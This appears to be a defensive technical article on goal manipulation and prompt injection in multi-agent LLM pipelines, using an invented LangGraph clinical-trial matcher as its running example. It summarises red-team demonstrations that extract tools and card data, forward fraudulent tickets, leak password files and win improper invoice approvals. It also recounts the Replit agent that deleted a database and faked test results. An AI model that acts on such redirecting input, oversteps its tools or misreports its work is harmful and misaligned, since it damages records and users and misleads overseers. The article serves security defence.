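# Goal manipulation in multi-agent LLM systems: how user input redirects agents, and how to prevent it

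## What goal manipulation is and how a multi-agent pipeline works

Goal manipulation means getting an AI agent to pursue something other than its intended task, which covers what its owner built it to do, for whom and within what limits. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, running in a loop that lets it choose and call software tools. Some tools only look things up, but others change a medical record, send an email or spend money. A person who redirects an agent that can do these things can cause real damage with a few typed sentences. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks, has catalogued the problem since February 2025 under the name Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation.

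Many systems now divide one request among several agents. In such a multi-agent pipeline, the user's words pass through more than one model before the system acts, so it helps to understand first how a single agent turns text into an action.

### How a single agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot open a database. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes an agent from a model by its ability to keep state across turns, carry out plans over several steps and change its surroundings through tools.

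Ordinary code around the model supplies these abilities. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions for its job, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When a user's message arrives, the program combines it with the system prompt and tool list and calls the model. The model outputs either a reply or a structured request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting a tool.

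Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write one pass of this loop as a function. Put into words, it is:

tool call = Agent(system prompt, user's message, history, outside content)

The history contains earlier tool calls and their results. The outside content is anything the agent has fetched, such as a web page or an email. The output is either nothing or a tool name with its arguments.

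The four inputs deserve very different degrees of trust. The developer wrote the first, the user wrote the second, and a stranger may have written the fourth, but all of them reach the model as text. A model trained to give the system prompt more weight tends to do so, but the program doesn't enforce this. A conventional database program can keep commands separate from the data they work on, while an agent has no equally firm boundary between the two.

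### What LangGraph adds

Developers split work among agents mostly for practical reasons. An agent with direct access to every calendar and email function has to choose among many similar tools. If performance suffers, LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, suggests dividing the tools among several agents with their own instructions. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only for a substantial improvement, such as better separation of capabilities, because splitting too early creates more prompts and more points that need approval. The division seems to help security by letting developers keep a dangerous tool away from most of the agents, but to weaken it by creating handovers where one agent's text becomes another agent's instructions.

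LangChain's *Graph API* describes a LangGraph program as a graph made up of state, nodes and edges. The state is the data that the whole program shares. Nodes are functions that read the state and return updates to it; they may call a language model or just run ordinary code. Edges determine which node runs next. Some edges are fixed, while others call a routing function that chooses the next node based on the current state. A run proceeds in rounds called super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel belong to the same round. The run begins at a virtual node called START, which passes the user's input into the graph. START doesn't inspect that input, so developers who want it inspected have to build that step themselves.

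The state consists of named slots, which LangChain calls channels, and each channel has a rule for merging updates, called a reducer. By default, a new value overwrites the old one. The usual reducer for conversation history appends each new message to a list, so the user's original words remain available to every later node that reads it. Developers can also declare which channels a node takes as input, but this is not a security boundary, because LangChain notes that the node may still update every other channel in the graph. A search agent that takes in only a query could still overwrite the channel where another agent looks for a patient's number, if the search agent's code returned such an update.

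LangGraph has no dedicated component for the coordinator, the agent that splits a request and assigns the pieces. Older examples often use the langgraph-supervisor package, but LangChain no longer actively maintains it, according to the company's *Migrate from langgraph-supervisor*. The replacement is a main agent that calls the other agents as tools. LangChain explains that the main agent chooses which subagent to call, writes its input and combines the results, and that subagents keep no memory between calls by default.

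The arrangement affects which agents see the user's message. Agents that share one message list all see the user's exact words. In the newer pattern, a subagent sees only what the coordinator wrote for it, unless the developer passes the history along. This may be safer against some attacks. But if the coordinator has already taken on the wrong goal, it will write instructions for that goal, and the subagent can't check them against the original message.

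The last piece is memory. A checkpointer saves a snapshot of the state at each super-step and files the snapshots by thread, LangChain's word for the series of runs that belong to one conversation. Saved checkpoints let a conversation continue the next day, and they let a run pause while a person approves something. A separate facility, the store, keeps data across threads. Checkpoints have two consequences for a system with write tools, the tools that change something outside the conversation:

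- A message that redirected an agent stays in the saved thread, so the agent reads it again on the next turn.
- A checkpoint holds the graph's state and not the outside world. Going back to an earlier snapshot does not restore a database entry that a tool has since changed. And because a node that pauses starts again from its first line, an edit made before the pause happens a second time unless the developer has guarded against it.

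### The running example

In April 2025 OWASP held a hackathon in New York at which participants had about two hours to build agents, whether knowingly insecure or not. One entry was a LangGraph system in which several agents collected clinical trials from the web and matched them to patients in a local database. OWASP reported that a user could have got the system to edit a patient's information. The layout below is modelled on that entry, but the division into three agents, the tools and the clinic are invented.

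| Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Splits the request, assigns the parts, writes the answer | None |
| Web-search agent | Finds trials that are recruiting | Search trials |
| Matching agent | Compares a patient with each trial's entry criteria | Read patient record; update patient record |

The users are clinic staff. In normal use, a nurse asks which trials might suit a patient. The message enters the shared state, and the coordinator sends the work to the web-search agent, which adds a list of trials to the message history. The matching agent then reads the patient's record, compares it with the trials' entry criteria and notes any suitable trial on the record. Finally, the coordinator writes the reply.

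The pipeline's only write tool updates the patient's record. The intended task only needs it to fill in the trial matches field, but the tool as written takes a patient number, a field name and a new value, and it accepts any field. All three agents read and add to one message list, and nothing checks the user's message before it enters the pipeline.

### OWASP's definition and its five scenarios

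OWASP's *Agentic AI* (version 1.1, December 2025) gives the current definition of goal manipulation, labeled T6 in its list of 17 threats to agents. OWASP defines it as attackers exploiting "the lack of separation between data and instructions" to alter an agent's planning, reasoning or self-evaluation. It lists prompt injections, compromised data sources and malicious tools as the means of attack.

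Prompt injection is the most important route here, and it has two forms. In direct prompt injection, the redirecting instructions are in what the user types. In indirect prompt injection, they are in content the agent reads, such as a web page, while the user's own request is harmless. Ying and colleagues tested both on agents without defences. Simply adding an instruction to the user's input achieved the attacker's aim in 97% of attempts. Adding one in the same way to content the agent fetched succeeded in under 3%, although a more insistent wording reached 45%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test sets. In the first, the attack swaps one language task for another, while in the second, agents use tools in simulated workplaces. A high figure for user input is still to be expected, because developers train these models to follow the user's instructions.

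Goal manipulation is the result an attacker wants to achieve through prompt injection. OWASP describes T6 as an extension of prompt injection because an attacker can plant objectives that shift an agent's reasoning over a long stretch of work, not just in one answer.

Five scenarios illustrate the threat, and they differ in where the attack starts. Direct plan injection always starts with the user, who tells a chatbot to disregard its original instructions and chain tools together for another purpose, such as sending unauthorised emails. Gradual plan injection can also start with the user, but the attacker introduces small sub-goals over time, each a plausible next step, until the plan has drifted away from the original objective. The trial matcher would be a plausible target because its saved threads carry every earlier step forward. A user could first ask the agents to point out old entries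 in a record, and only later get them to treat correcting those entries as part of matching.

Indirect plan injection starts in a tool's output. In the trial matcher, that output could be a web page about a trial that contains hidden instructions, and the user's message only triggers the search.

OWASP does not specify where the other two scenarios start. In the reflection loop trap, an attacker sends an agent into endless self-analysis, which keeps it from doing its work. A user's message could do this to an agent that reviews its own output, though it would stall the system rather than alter a record. LangGraph caps the number of super-steps in a run, but the default cap in LangChain's current version is 10,007, which is too high to offer much protection. Meta-learning vulnerability injection corrupts the mechanism a system uses to improve itself. User messages could start this attack only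 in a system that learns from its conversations, and the trial matcher does not.

### Agent Goal Hijack, and how much evidence there is

In the same month, OWASP released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, to which OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed. Its first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), illustrates it with hidden prompts that turned workplace assistants into "silent exfiltration engines" and cites the EchoLeak incident as a case. It also says that OWASP aligned the longer threat guide with the new list, so T6 and ASI01 largely overlap. However, the ASI01 example is an indirect injection, and someone who knew only that example might look for the danger solely in documents and web pages. T6 also includes direct plan injection,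 where the attacker can be the user typing the prompt.

How often goal manipulation happens is less clear than its rankings suggest. Prompt injection came first for the third year running in OWASP's separate list for LLM applications in August 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded cases. For that edition, OWASP (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, says in the announcement that the two agree most clearly on the third-ranked risk, excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power than it needs. The incident record therefore supports concern about what a misled agent can reach more firmly than it supports any estimate of how often attackers mislead one.

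### What goal manipulation is not

Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to produce text that its maker has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. An earlier version of *LLM01*, OWASP's entry on prompt injection, gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, but the two differ greatly for the trial matcher. A request to change a patient's date of birth contains nothing offensive or dangerous, and it would be routine in a hospital's records office. It is wrong here only because this system has a different purpose. Training a model to refuse harmful content therefore gives little protection against such requests.

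An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved. OWASP lists this as a separate threat, T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, which its summary table says can arise "without direct malicious input". (The longer entry on T7 is less clear, because it also includes attackers who exploit prompt injection.) In the Replit incident, for example, a coding agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the incident under rogue agents, the tenth entry on their list. The source of the wrong goal matters in practice because a developer can try to control input, but checking messages will not help if the goal arose inside the model. Limits on the agent's tools may contain the damage in either case.

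### Three kinds of user

A user's message can lead to an improper edit in the trial matcher in three ways, which call for different defences.

A hostile user wants the edit, knows that the system should not make it, and can reword the request after every refusal or try again another day. The user gains most when the agent has permissions that the user lacks. OWASP applies the established security term "confused deputy" to an agent that is tricked into using its higher privileges on the user's behalf. For example, a receptionist whose own login cannot change a diagnosis may be able to change one through the matching agent.

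An honest user can also ask for something out of scope. For example, a nurse looking for trials notices that an allergy is missing from the record and asks the system to add it. She isn't trying to override or hide anything. A strict reading of OWASP's definition excludes her because it refers to attackers, yet the hackathon finding that OWASP filed under T6 was a plain request of this kind. A filter for suspicious wording won't stop her request, because its wording isn't suspicious. Unlike an attacker, she should also get a response that tells her where to report the allergy.

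The third is an honest user who pastes in hostile text. A doctor copies a trial invitation from an email into the chat and asks whether a patient qualifies, without noticing that the email contains instructions to alter the record. The usual division of prompt injection into direct and indirect fits this case poorly, because the instructions arrive in the user's message, as in direct injection, but an outsider wrote them and the user means no harm, as in indirect injection. A defence that checks each action against the user's message would be checking it partly against the attacker's words. Asking the doctor to confirm the edit might well work, since she never wanted it, but a hostile user would approve it.

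## Tracing a user's message to a changed record

According to OWASP, the code for the trial-matching system at its New York hackathon didn't validate incoming prompts by checking whether they were acceptable, or sanitise them by removing unacceptable content. OWASP therefore expected the agents to carry out a request to edit a patient's record.

### What the hackathon finding is worth

The finding comes from Agentic Radar, a scanner made by the security company SplxAI. OWASP presents the code at fault but does not report that anyone tried the attack, so there is no success rate, and the claim that the agents would comply is a prediction. The prediction seems reasonable, since OWASP mentions nothing between the request and the database except the models, but a model might still have refused the request or misunderstood it.

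In the nearest measurements, Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked the coordinator of a six-agent system through its user input and succeeded in 16% to 22% of attempts, depending on the technique. These figures are only a rough guide because they used models from 2024, reported the worst result of three, and wrote openly hostile messages. A polite request to correct a record could well succeed more often.

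A second LangGraph entry, an agent that wrote and ran SQL database queries, had a related flaw at a later step. One of its tools used a language model to improve a query, and the code then ran the result without validating it. A scanner from another company, Pensar, found the flaw, and OWASP classified it under a different threat, Tool Misuse. Checking the user's message would not have been enough, because the dangerous query might not exist until a model writes it.

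The builders ranged from students to senior architects. Their work supports OWASP's conclusion that an insecure agent is very easy to write. It doesn't show how common these flaws are in working systems, because the builders had only two hours and were invited to build insecure agents.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a receptionist at the clinic asks the trial matcher which diabetes trials might suit patient 2041, and adds that the patient's diagnosis should be type 2 diabetes, not type 1. Her own login to the records system does not let her change a diagnosis. Her message would look the same whether she had misread a letter or wanted to get a relative into a trial.

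The table traces her request through the pipeline, assuming each model follows the instructions in its input. Messages are never removed from the shared list, so after each step it also holds everything in the rows above.

| Step | What the step adds to the shared message list | Diagnosis on the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. START passes the message in | The receptionist's request, word for word | Type 1 |
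| 2. Coordinator splits the request | Two assignments: find trials for type 2 diabetes; correct the diagnosis and match the patient | Type 1 |
| 3. Web-search agent searches | The search call, its results and a list of recruiting trials | Type 1 |
| 4. Matching agent reads the record | The read call and the patient's record, with the old diagnosis | Type 1 |
| 5. Matching agent corrects the record | An update call with the patient number, the field "diagnosis" and the new value; the tool's confirmation | Type 2 |
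| 6. Matching agent compares and notes the match | A second update call, for the trial matches field, and a summary | Type 2 |
| 7. Coordinator answers | A reply that lists the trials and mentions the correction | Type 2 |

The important change happens at step 2, when the coordinator assigns the edit the user asked for in the same form as the legitimate half of the work. The web-search agent also reads the edit request, but it has no tool that could act on it.

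At step 5 the matching agent outputs a tool name and three arguments. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the code that runs next. LangGraph looks up the tool by name and runs it. The code usually checks that the arguments have the right shape, but no default step checks whether these particular values are allowed. A patient number, a field name and a piece of text have the shape the update tool expects, so the record changes.

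The matching agent then compares the type 2 trials found at step 3 with a record that now also lists type 2. It may note a trial for which the patient does not qualify, and a doctor who opened the record would find nothing inconsistent. Unless the database keeps its own history, the old diagnosis remains only in the message list, where it was added at step 4.

LangChain's older supervisor library let developers choose whether to add an agent's whole message history to the shared list or only its last message. With the second option, the list would omit both the read call and the update call, and anyone investigating later would have to rely on the matching agent's summary. The newer layout, in which the matching agent may see only the coordinator's assignment, would not have prevented the edit.

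### The four missing checks

No step in the trace compares the request with the intended task. A check at step 1 or 2 could have separated the trial search from the edit and allowed only the search. It would also have blocked the honest nurse's request about the missing allergy, which is right for this system, provided she gets a useful answer. For the check to work, someone must first write down the intended task precisely enough to compare requests with it.

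The pipeline can't check whether this user is allowed to make the change, because it has no record of who is typing or what that person may do. The update tool uses the pipeline's own login, so the database checks the pipeline's permissions, not the receptionist's. Checking the receptionist's permissions before step 5 would have blocked the edit, but it wouldn't have stopped the same edit from a doctor who is allowed to change diagnoses.

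**Are the tool's arguments within limits?** The update tool accepts any field, although the intended task needs only one. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and deciding whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead, two controls that developers tend to confuse. The three toolkits in the audit, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's, provide the first by default but not the second. In a demonstration with a mocked payment system, LangChain's ordinary code ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A fixed script stood in for a misled model, so the test shows how the framework handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often models make one.

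**Is an agent treating another agent's text as an instruction?** The matching agent acts on the coordinator's assignment without checking where it came from. In the sample code in LangChain's *Subagents*, the specialist receives the coordinator's text in a message labelled as the user's, so it gives that text the weight it was trained to give user messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers do not generally train models to question a user's authority.

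In the receptionist's case, the coordinator passed on what she had asked for, so the missing check on other agents' text did little extra harm. The missing check would matter more at step 3 if a trial's web page contained hidden instructions. The web-search agent could copy them into the message list, and the matching agent would read them alongside its real assignment.

None of the four measures would be enough alone. Limiting the tool's arguments would protect the diagnosis no matter who sent the message, even a doctor who had pasted in a hostile email. But it would still let through a false entry in the trial matches field, because the tool is meant to change that field.

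### The confused deputy

The receptionist got her edit because the matching agent used a permission she lacked, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The term predates language models by many years. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, where the operators had given it permission to write. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the file, and the billing information was lost.

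Hardy traces the fault to authority from two sources. The compiler had its own permission to use the system directory and the user's permission to use the user's files, and it could not specify which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Something similar could happen to the trial matcher. A function that updates a patient's record may be safe in a program that only a records clerk can run, but unsafe once an agent can call it for anyone who types a message.

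*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for agents exactly. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone or something that acts and a resource that it may access. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) is not in R, but (agent, resource) is in R.

The receptionist is not allowed to change the diagnosis field, but the trial-matching agent is. The definition does not cover a doctor who is already allowed to change diagnoses. If the agent changes one at her request, it goes beyond its intended task without giving her any right she lacks. Checking the user's rights therefore cannot replace checking whether the request falls within the agent's task.

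Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler permission to write to a specific file along with the request, so that the compiler would write debugging output only where the user could. The trial matcher could similarly use the pipeline's login for the trial matches field and the receptionist's own login for anything else she asks for. The database would then refuse the edit, regardless of how the models interpreted her message.

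In a multi-agent system, instructions can also come from another agent. The trial matcher's coordinator has no tools, so it cannot edit a record itself, but it can tell the matching agent to do so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this problem, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Withholding the write tool from the coordinator therefore removes less risk than the system's layout suggests.

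A user's limits can also get lost when one agent passes a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user allows a coordinator agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The coordinator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment goes through because the finance agent holds a valid credential. The payment service can confirm which program is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email started the call.

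### Two demonstrations on commercial platforms

Security companies have carried out attacks of this kind on products that businesses can buy, though only on test systems of their own.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a single travel-booking agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for building agents. Tenable filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and card numbers, then gave the agent restrictive instructions and tools to create, look up and edit bookings. The agent at first refused to say which tools it had, but it listed them all in response to a slightly reworded request.

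The lookup tool was supposed to return one booking at a time. When the testers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the tool three times and returned the card details for each. They then asked the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did, because its permission to edit bookings covered the price field as well as dates and guest numbers.

The price change closely resembles the receptionist's edit, except that editing bookings was part of the travel agent's job. Checking only that the request concerned a customer's booking would therefore have let it through, but limiting which fields the tool could change would have stopped it. Protecting the card details would have required checking that the customer owned the booking. Tenable does not give the number of attempts, and it sells products for finding such problems, so the demonstration is best read as proof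 that the attack is possible.

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reports a second test, which involved several agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a sample application that Amazon publishes for Bedrock Agents, its service for building and running agents. The application had a coordinator and three specialists, which dealt with energy forecasts, solar panels and peak loads. The testers acted as a legitimate user who had access only to the chat window. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. The testers did not enable Bedrock's optional filters, called guardrails, or the optional stage that screens requests before the agents see them.

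To prepare the attack, the testers first worked out whether every request went to the coordinator or whether a router sent simple ones straight to a specialist. They then had to find out which specialists existed. The coordinator had been instructed in its prompt not to reveal information about its agents, but when the testers asked in general terms what its collaborators could do, it answered in enough detail to identify each one's purpose. The testers then told the coordinator to forward a text to the solar panel agent without rewording it. That agent had a tool for opening support tickets about solar panel faults it could not resolve automatically. It used the tool to open a fraudulent ticket for a refund and credits, and the log shows that the tool ran with exactly the content the testers had supplied.

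This trace follows the same steps as the receptionist's, but with a more determined user. The coordinator turned a user's text into an instruction, and the specialist acted on it with a tool the user could not have called directly. The router makes defense harder because a scope check in the coordinator's prompt would not cover the simple requests that bypass the coordinator.

Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock, and turning on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all of the attacks. However, Unit 42 does not report trying to rewrite the attacks to get past the guardrail. The section on checking input discusses how well such filters stop rewritten attacks.

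### When extra agents help, and when they hurt

SplxAI, the company behind the hackathon scanner, has tested two LangGraph systems in which the first agent stopped an attack until the testers disguised it.

Gojsalic and Dumančić (2025), in *The AI Agents That Trust Too Much*, attacked LangManus, an open-source system whose agents share one record of the whole conversation. When they openly asked it to read a sensitive file and send out the contents, the coordinator blocked the request. They then asked for a report on Gothic cathedrals and attached a script, presented as a routine diagnostic, and the coordinator let the request through. The planning agent listed the diagnostic as a task without copying the script into the plan, and another agent assigned it to the coding agent. The coding agent found the script in the shared record and ran it, leaking the contents of files that typically hold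 passwords and keys. The user received a report on cathedrals that did not mention the diagnostic.

Anyone reviewing that plan would have seen only a harmless-looking diagnostic. In a milder test on the same system, the planning agent added fields outside the expected format to its plan, and nothing rejected them. Gojsalic and Dumančić write that the attack needed no adversarial prompt tricks, which seems inconsistent with a message that contained a fake system notice. They are still right that, in this design, one agent's approval was enough for all the others. All the agents but the planner ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

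The other system was a fitness coach whose agents ran in sequence. An enrichment agent rewrote the user's question, a router picked a nutrition or workout specialist, and a reporter wrote the answer. In SPLX's *Red Teaming AI Agents* (2025), the testers first sent a message that asked about push-ups and requested the contents of a password file. The attack failed at the enrichment agent, which dropped the request for the file when it rewrote the question and added that the user did not want sensitive information.

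In the second attempt, the testers wrote separate instructions for each agent in the chain. They told the enrichment agent to copy the text unchanged, presented reading the file as an audit that the workout plan required, and told the reporter to print the result in full. The output included the passwords along with the push-up advice. The testers then gave the agents stricter system prompts, and the same attack failed, but the testers did not try a different attack against the new prompts.

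The failed first attempt suggests that an agent that rewrites the user's message can accidentally remove a careless attack. SPLX goes further and concludes that dividing the work sensibly among several agents makes a system inherently safer than giving it all to one, but the test can't support this because SPLX never gave the same request to a single agent. Repeating the attack may also overcome this kind of protection. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a single injection against a coordinator with sub-agents failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. The sample is tiny, but the repeated attempts match what a hostile user could do.

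Two larger studies did compare single agents with groups. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave the same adversarial requests to a single agent and to several multi-agent layouts, all using GPT-4o. The table shows the share of harmful tasks completed by the single agent and by two layouts with a coordinator. Magentic-One is a multi-agent system from Microsoft.

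| Type of task (benchmark) | Single agent | LangGraph coordinator | Magentic-One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code (RedCode) | 62.5% | 52.8% | 83.7% |
| Instructions injected into a harmless request (Agent Security Bench) | 81.5% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| Harmful tasks on websites (SafeArena) | 46.0% | 16.8% | 33.6% |
| Harmful use of tools (AgentHarm) | 57.3% | 19.0% | 29.0% |

LangGraph's layout did better than the single agent on all four. On harmful code, it refused less often (about 12% of tasks against 28%) and did better only because it failed at more of the tasks it attempted. On the other three, it refused more often. The improvement was small in the second row, which is closest to the receptionist's message because it involves an extra instruction inside an ordinary request.

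Arora and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two layouts to how much each specialist sees. Magentic-One's coordinator assigns single actions, such as clicking a button, and the agent that receives one cannot tell what it is for. LangGraph's specialists receive larger pieces of work along with their context.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* when they varied the layout and kept the tasks the same. GPT-4o alone completed 10% of harmful browser tasks. A coordinator with one agent to carry out its plans completed 5%, perhaps because a separate model now handled the planning and refused more often. Splitting the browser actions between two specialists raised the figure to 38%. The specialists were also slightly better at legitimate tasks, so a developer who tested only for performance would have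 picked the more dangerous design.

No layout was safest on every task. For harmful code, a single agent had a completion rate of 9.4%. A coordinator with one helper did worse, and a chain of four specialists did worst, at 42.5%. Letting every agent see the full history, as the trial matcher does, did not reliably help. With a coordinator and four specialists, harmful completions rose from 31% to 33% on browser tasks and from 17.5% to 23.8% on code. Using a newer model made much more difference than any layout. GPT-5.4's rate of harmful completions never exceeded 3% on browser tasks and was always zero on code.

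That last result is only partly reassuring for the trial matcher. Both studies mostly used requests that a well-trained model can recognise as harmful, but a request to change a diagnosis from type 1 to type 2 doesn't look harmful. A stronger model may interpret the whole message correctly and still make the edit, because it has no instructions that prohibit this user or this system from making it.

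Strong models also lose some of their advantage when they delegate to weak ones. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among genuine files and had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex answer questions from them. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it accepted a set of forgeries in 1 of 180 cases. When it had to delegate the reading to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, the forgeries succeeded in 75 of 180. They never succeeded when a second Opus 5 did the reading, so delegation alone did not cause the failures. Opus 5 noticed the forgery's missing provenance every time it opened the file, while Haiku mentioned it in its reports in only 96 of 180 cases.

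The result depends on the type of forgery. A forgery posing as a correction to an earlier record succeeded against Codex's stronger model in 172 of 180 cases, with no weaker model involved, whereas explicit instructions addressed to the reading agent failed everywhere. These tests also used forged files, not messages from a user. The trial matcher has the same arrangement, though, because its web-search agent reads pages written by strangers and reports to the other agents. A weak model in that role could pass on a false trial entry that a stronger one would have flagged, so using a cheaper model there is risky even though searching looks like the easiest job in the pipeline.

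## Stating the intended task, and how far instructions hold an agent to it

Someone at the clinic has to write down the trial matcher's intended task before the matcher can check a request against it. The developer must then decide whether to give the rules to the model as instructions or build them into the program.

### Writing the task down

A usable statement of the task specifies, for every action, who may ask for it, what the agent may do, which records and fields it may touch, and what happens to requests outside those limits. As far as possible, each entry should refer to something a program can look up, such as a login, a patient number or a field name. "Help staff with clinical trials" is too broad to be a useful rule, because correcting a diagnosis before a search arguably counts as help.

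For the trial matcher, the table could look like this.

| Action | Who may ask | Records and fields | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for trials | Any member of staff who has logged in | Public trial listings; no patient names or numbers in the search | Don't search; ask for other search terms |
| Read a record and compare it with entry criteria | Staff whose own login opens that record | One patient per request; only the fields that entry criteria use | Read nothing; tell the user who can grant access |
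| Note a matching trial | The same staff | That patient's trial matches field; only trials the search tool returned in this run | Write nothing; log the attempt |
| Change anything else | Nobody | None | Write nothing; tell the user where to report a correction; carry on with the rest of the request |

The agent can use the last row to decide the receptionist's request without guessing her motives. The row also covers the doctor who may change diagnoses elsewhere, and it gives the nurse with the missing allergy a place to take the problem.

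Filling in the table exposes problems that a general description would hide. The second column requires the pipeline to identify who is typing, which it currently doesn't do. The third row lets a program reject an invented trial, but no program can look up whether a real trial suits the patient, so that decision stays with the model and ultimately a doctor. A user can also get a bad match without editing anything, by stating a false diagnosis in the message. The table therefore needs a further rule that matching uses the values on the record even when the message gives different ones.

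Open Agent AI Security (2026) applied a similar format to FinBot, a deliberately insecure system that OWASP built for practice. Its automated review sets out FinBot's task as numbered rules and marks how far the code carries out each one. One rule, marked as a gap, is that FinBot takes no instructions from invoice content or any other field a vendor fills in. Another requires FinBot to record its reasoning for every decision, which the code does only partly. The review rates as critical a web address through which anyone could replace the goals in the agent's system prompt without logging in. Careful wording does not protect a rule if it is stored where an attacker can change it.

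### In the system prompt or in code

The rule that the agent may change only the trial matches field can be written in the system prompt or in code. If it is in the system prompt, the model reads it together with the user's message before deciding whether to call the update tool. If it is in code, the program checks the field's name after the model has produced the call and before the tool touches the database, and rejects the call if the name is not "trial matches".

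With a rule written in the prompt, a model can recognise a request for an edit even in words that no developer foresaw, carry out the permitted half of a mixed request, and politely explain why it refused the rest. But the result depends on how the model weighs the rule against the rest of its context, including what the user wrote. A check in code ignores the user's wording, but it can judge only the call and its arguments.

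Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026) write in *OWASP FinBot Lab* that "Prompt-based policies are guidelines, not enforcement". One of their exercises shows that a rule in code can also fail. FinBot's web interface limits each vendor to its own files, but the chat agent bypasses that interface and calls the file storage tool directly, so a vendor can ask the agent to list and delete another vendor's files. Because a rule in code applies only to requests that pass through it, the trial matcher's check is better placed in the update tool than on the page where staff type their messages.

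It makes sense to use both code and the prompt. Any decision a program can make from the table belongs in code, and the prompt can repeat those rules so that the agent doesn't attempt forbidden calls and can tell the user why it won't make them.

The wording of the prompt still deserves some care. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes rules written at several levels of precision. A vague version only asks the model to respect the instruction hierarchy (the order of priority among instructions). A more explicit one states whose instructions take precedence. The fullest version adds a fallback, telling the model to refuse the override and continue with the safe part of the task. The last column of the table provides the same kind of fallback. Without it, a model that notices the conflict may refuse the trial search along with the override.

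The paper's title states a less welcome result. Discriminability is how well a model tells requests it should refuse from requests it should accept, while response bias is its general readiness to refuse. If a system prompt mostly changes response bias, stricter wording will stop more improper edits partly by making the model refuse more often overall, which also blocks more legitimate work.

### How competing goals open a gap

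A prompt usually tells an agent what to achieve as well as what not to do, and a user can exploit the stated goal to get the agent to break the prohibitions.

In *Agentic Threats*, Allie Howe, who works on OWASP's agentic security project, demonstrated this with an invoice agent inspired by FinBot. The agent had a limit of $20,000 and a goal of processing invoices quickly. It correctly denied an invoice $1,000 over the limit, and denied it again when the user argued. Howe then asked the agent how it decided on approvals, to find out what its system prompt contained. When Howe then appealed to its goal of speed, the agent approved the invoice.

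The failed argument set the user's wishes against the developer's rule, while the successful appeal set one of the developer's own instructions against another. The agent had both instructions as text, but apparently nothing firm enough to establish that speed applied only to invoices within the limit. The user's message gave it a reason to favour speed this time, and it could approve the invoice while still following part of its prompt.

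The agent then denied another invoice, $1,500 over the limit, but approved it when Howe reminded it of the one it had just approved. Howe points out that a user could repeat this forever. In a LangGraph system, the saved thread would also hold the earlier approval, so a user could cite one improper edit to argue for the next.

FinBot has the same weakness by design. It began as a capture-the-flag contest, a security exercise in which players score by breaking in. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes its focus as goal manipulation. The version in OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) is a multi-agent platform that onboards vendors, checks for fraud and processes invoices. Oakley and Modalavalasa list six agents, including a coordinator. The invoice agent's speed priority is set to 0.9, which favours quick approval.

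In their workshop, players first get the invoice agent to reveal its decision rules by writing instructions into an invoice's description field, which the program pastes straight into the agent's prompt. They then register a vendor that the system rates as low-trust and submit an invoice of at least $10,000. The agent rejects the invoice if the description is plain, but approves the same amount for the same vendor if the description stresses urgency, authority or business continuity.

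Both systems were built to be broken, and neither source gives a success rate, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. The trial matcher could acquire the same weakness, though. A developer might sensibly write in the system prompt that the agents should keep records accurate, or match as many patients as possible, and the receptionist's correction would serve either goal. A safer prompt would include the limit in the goal, for example by telling the agents to match patients using the record as it stands.

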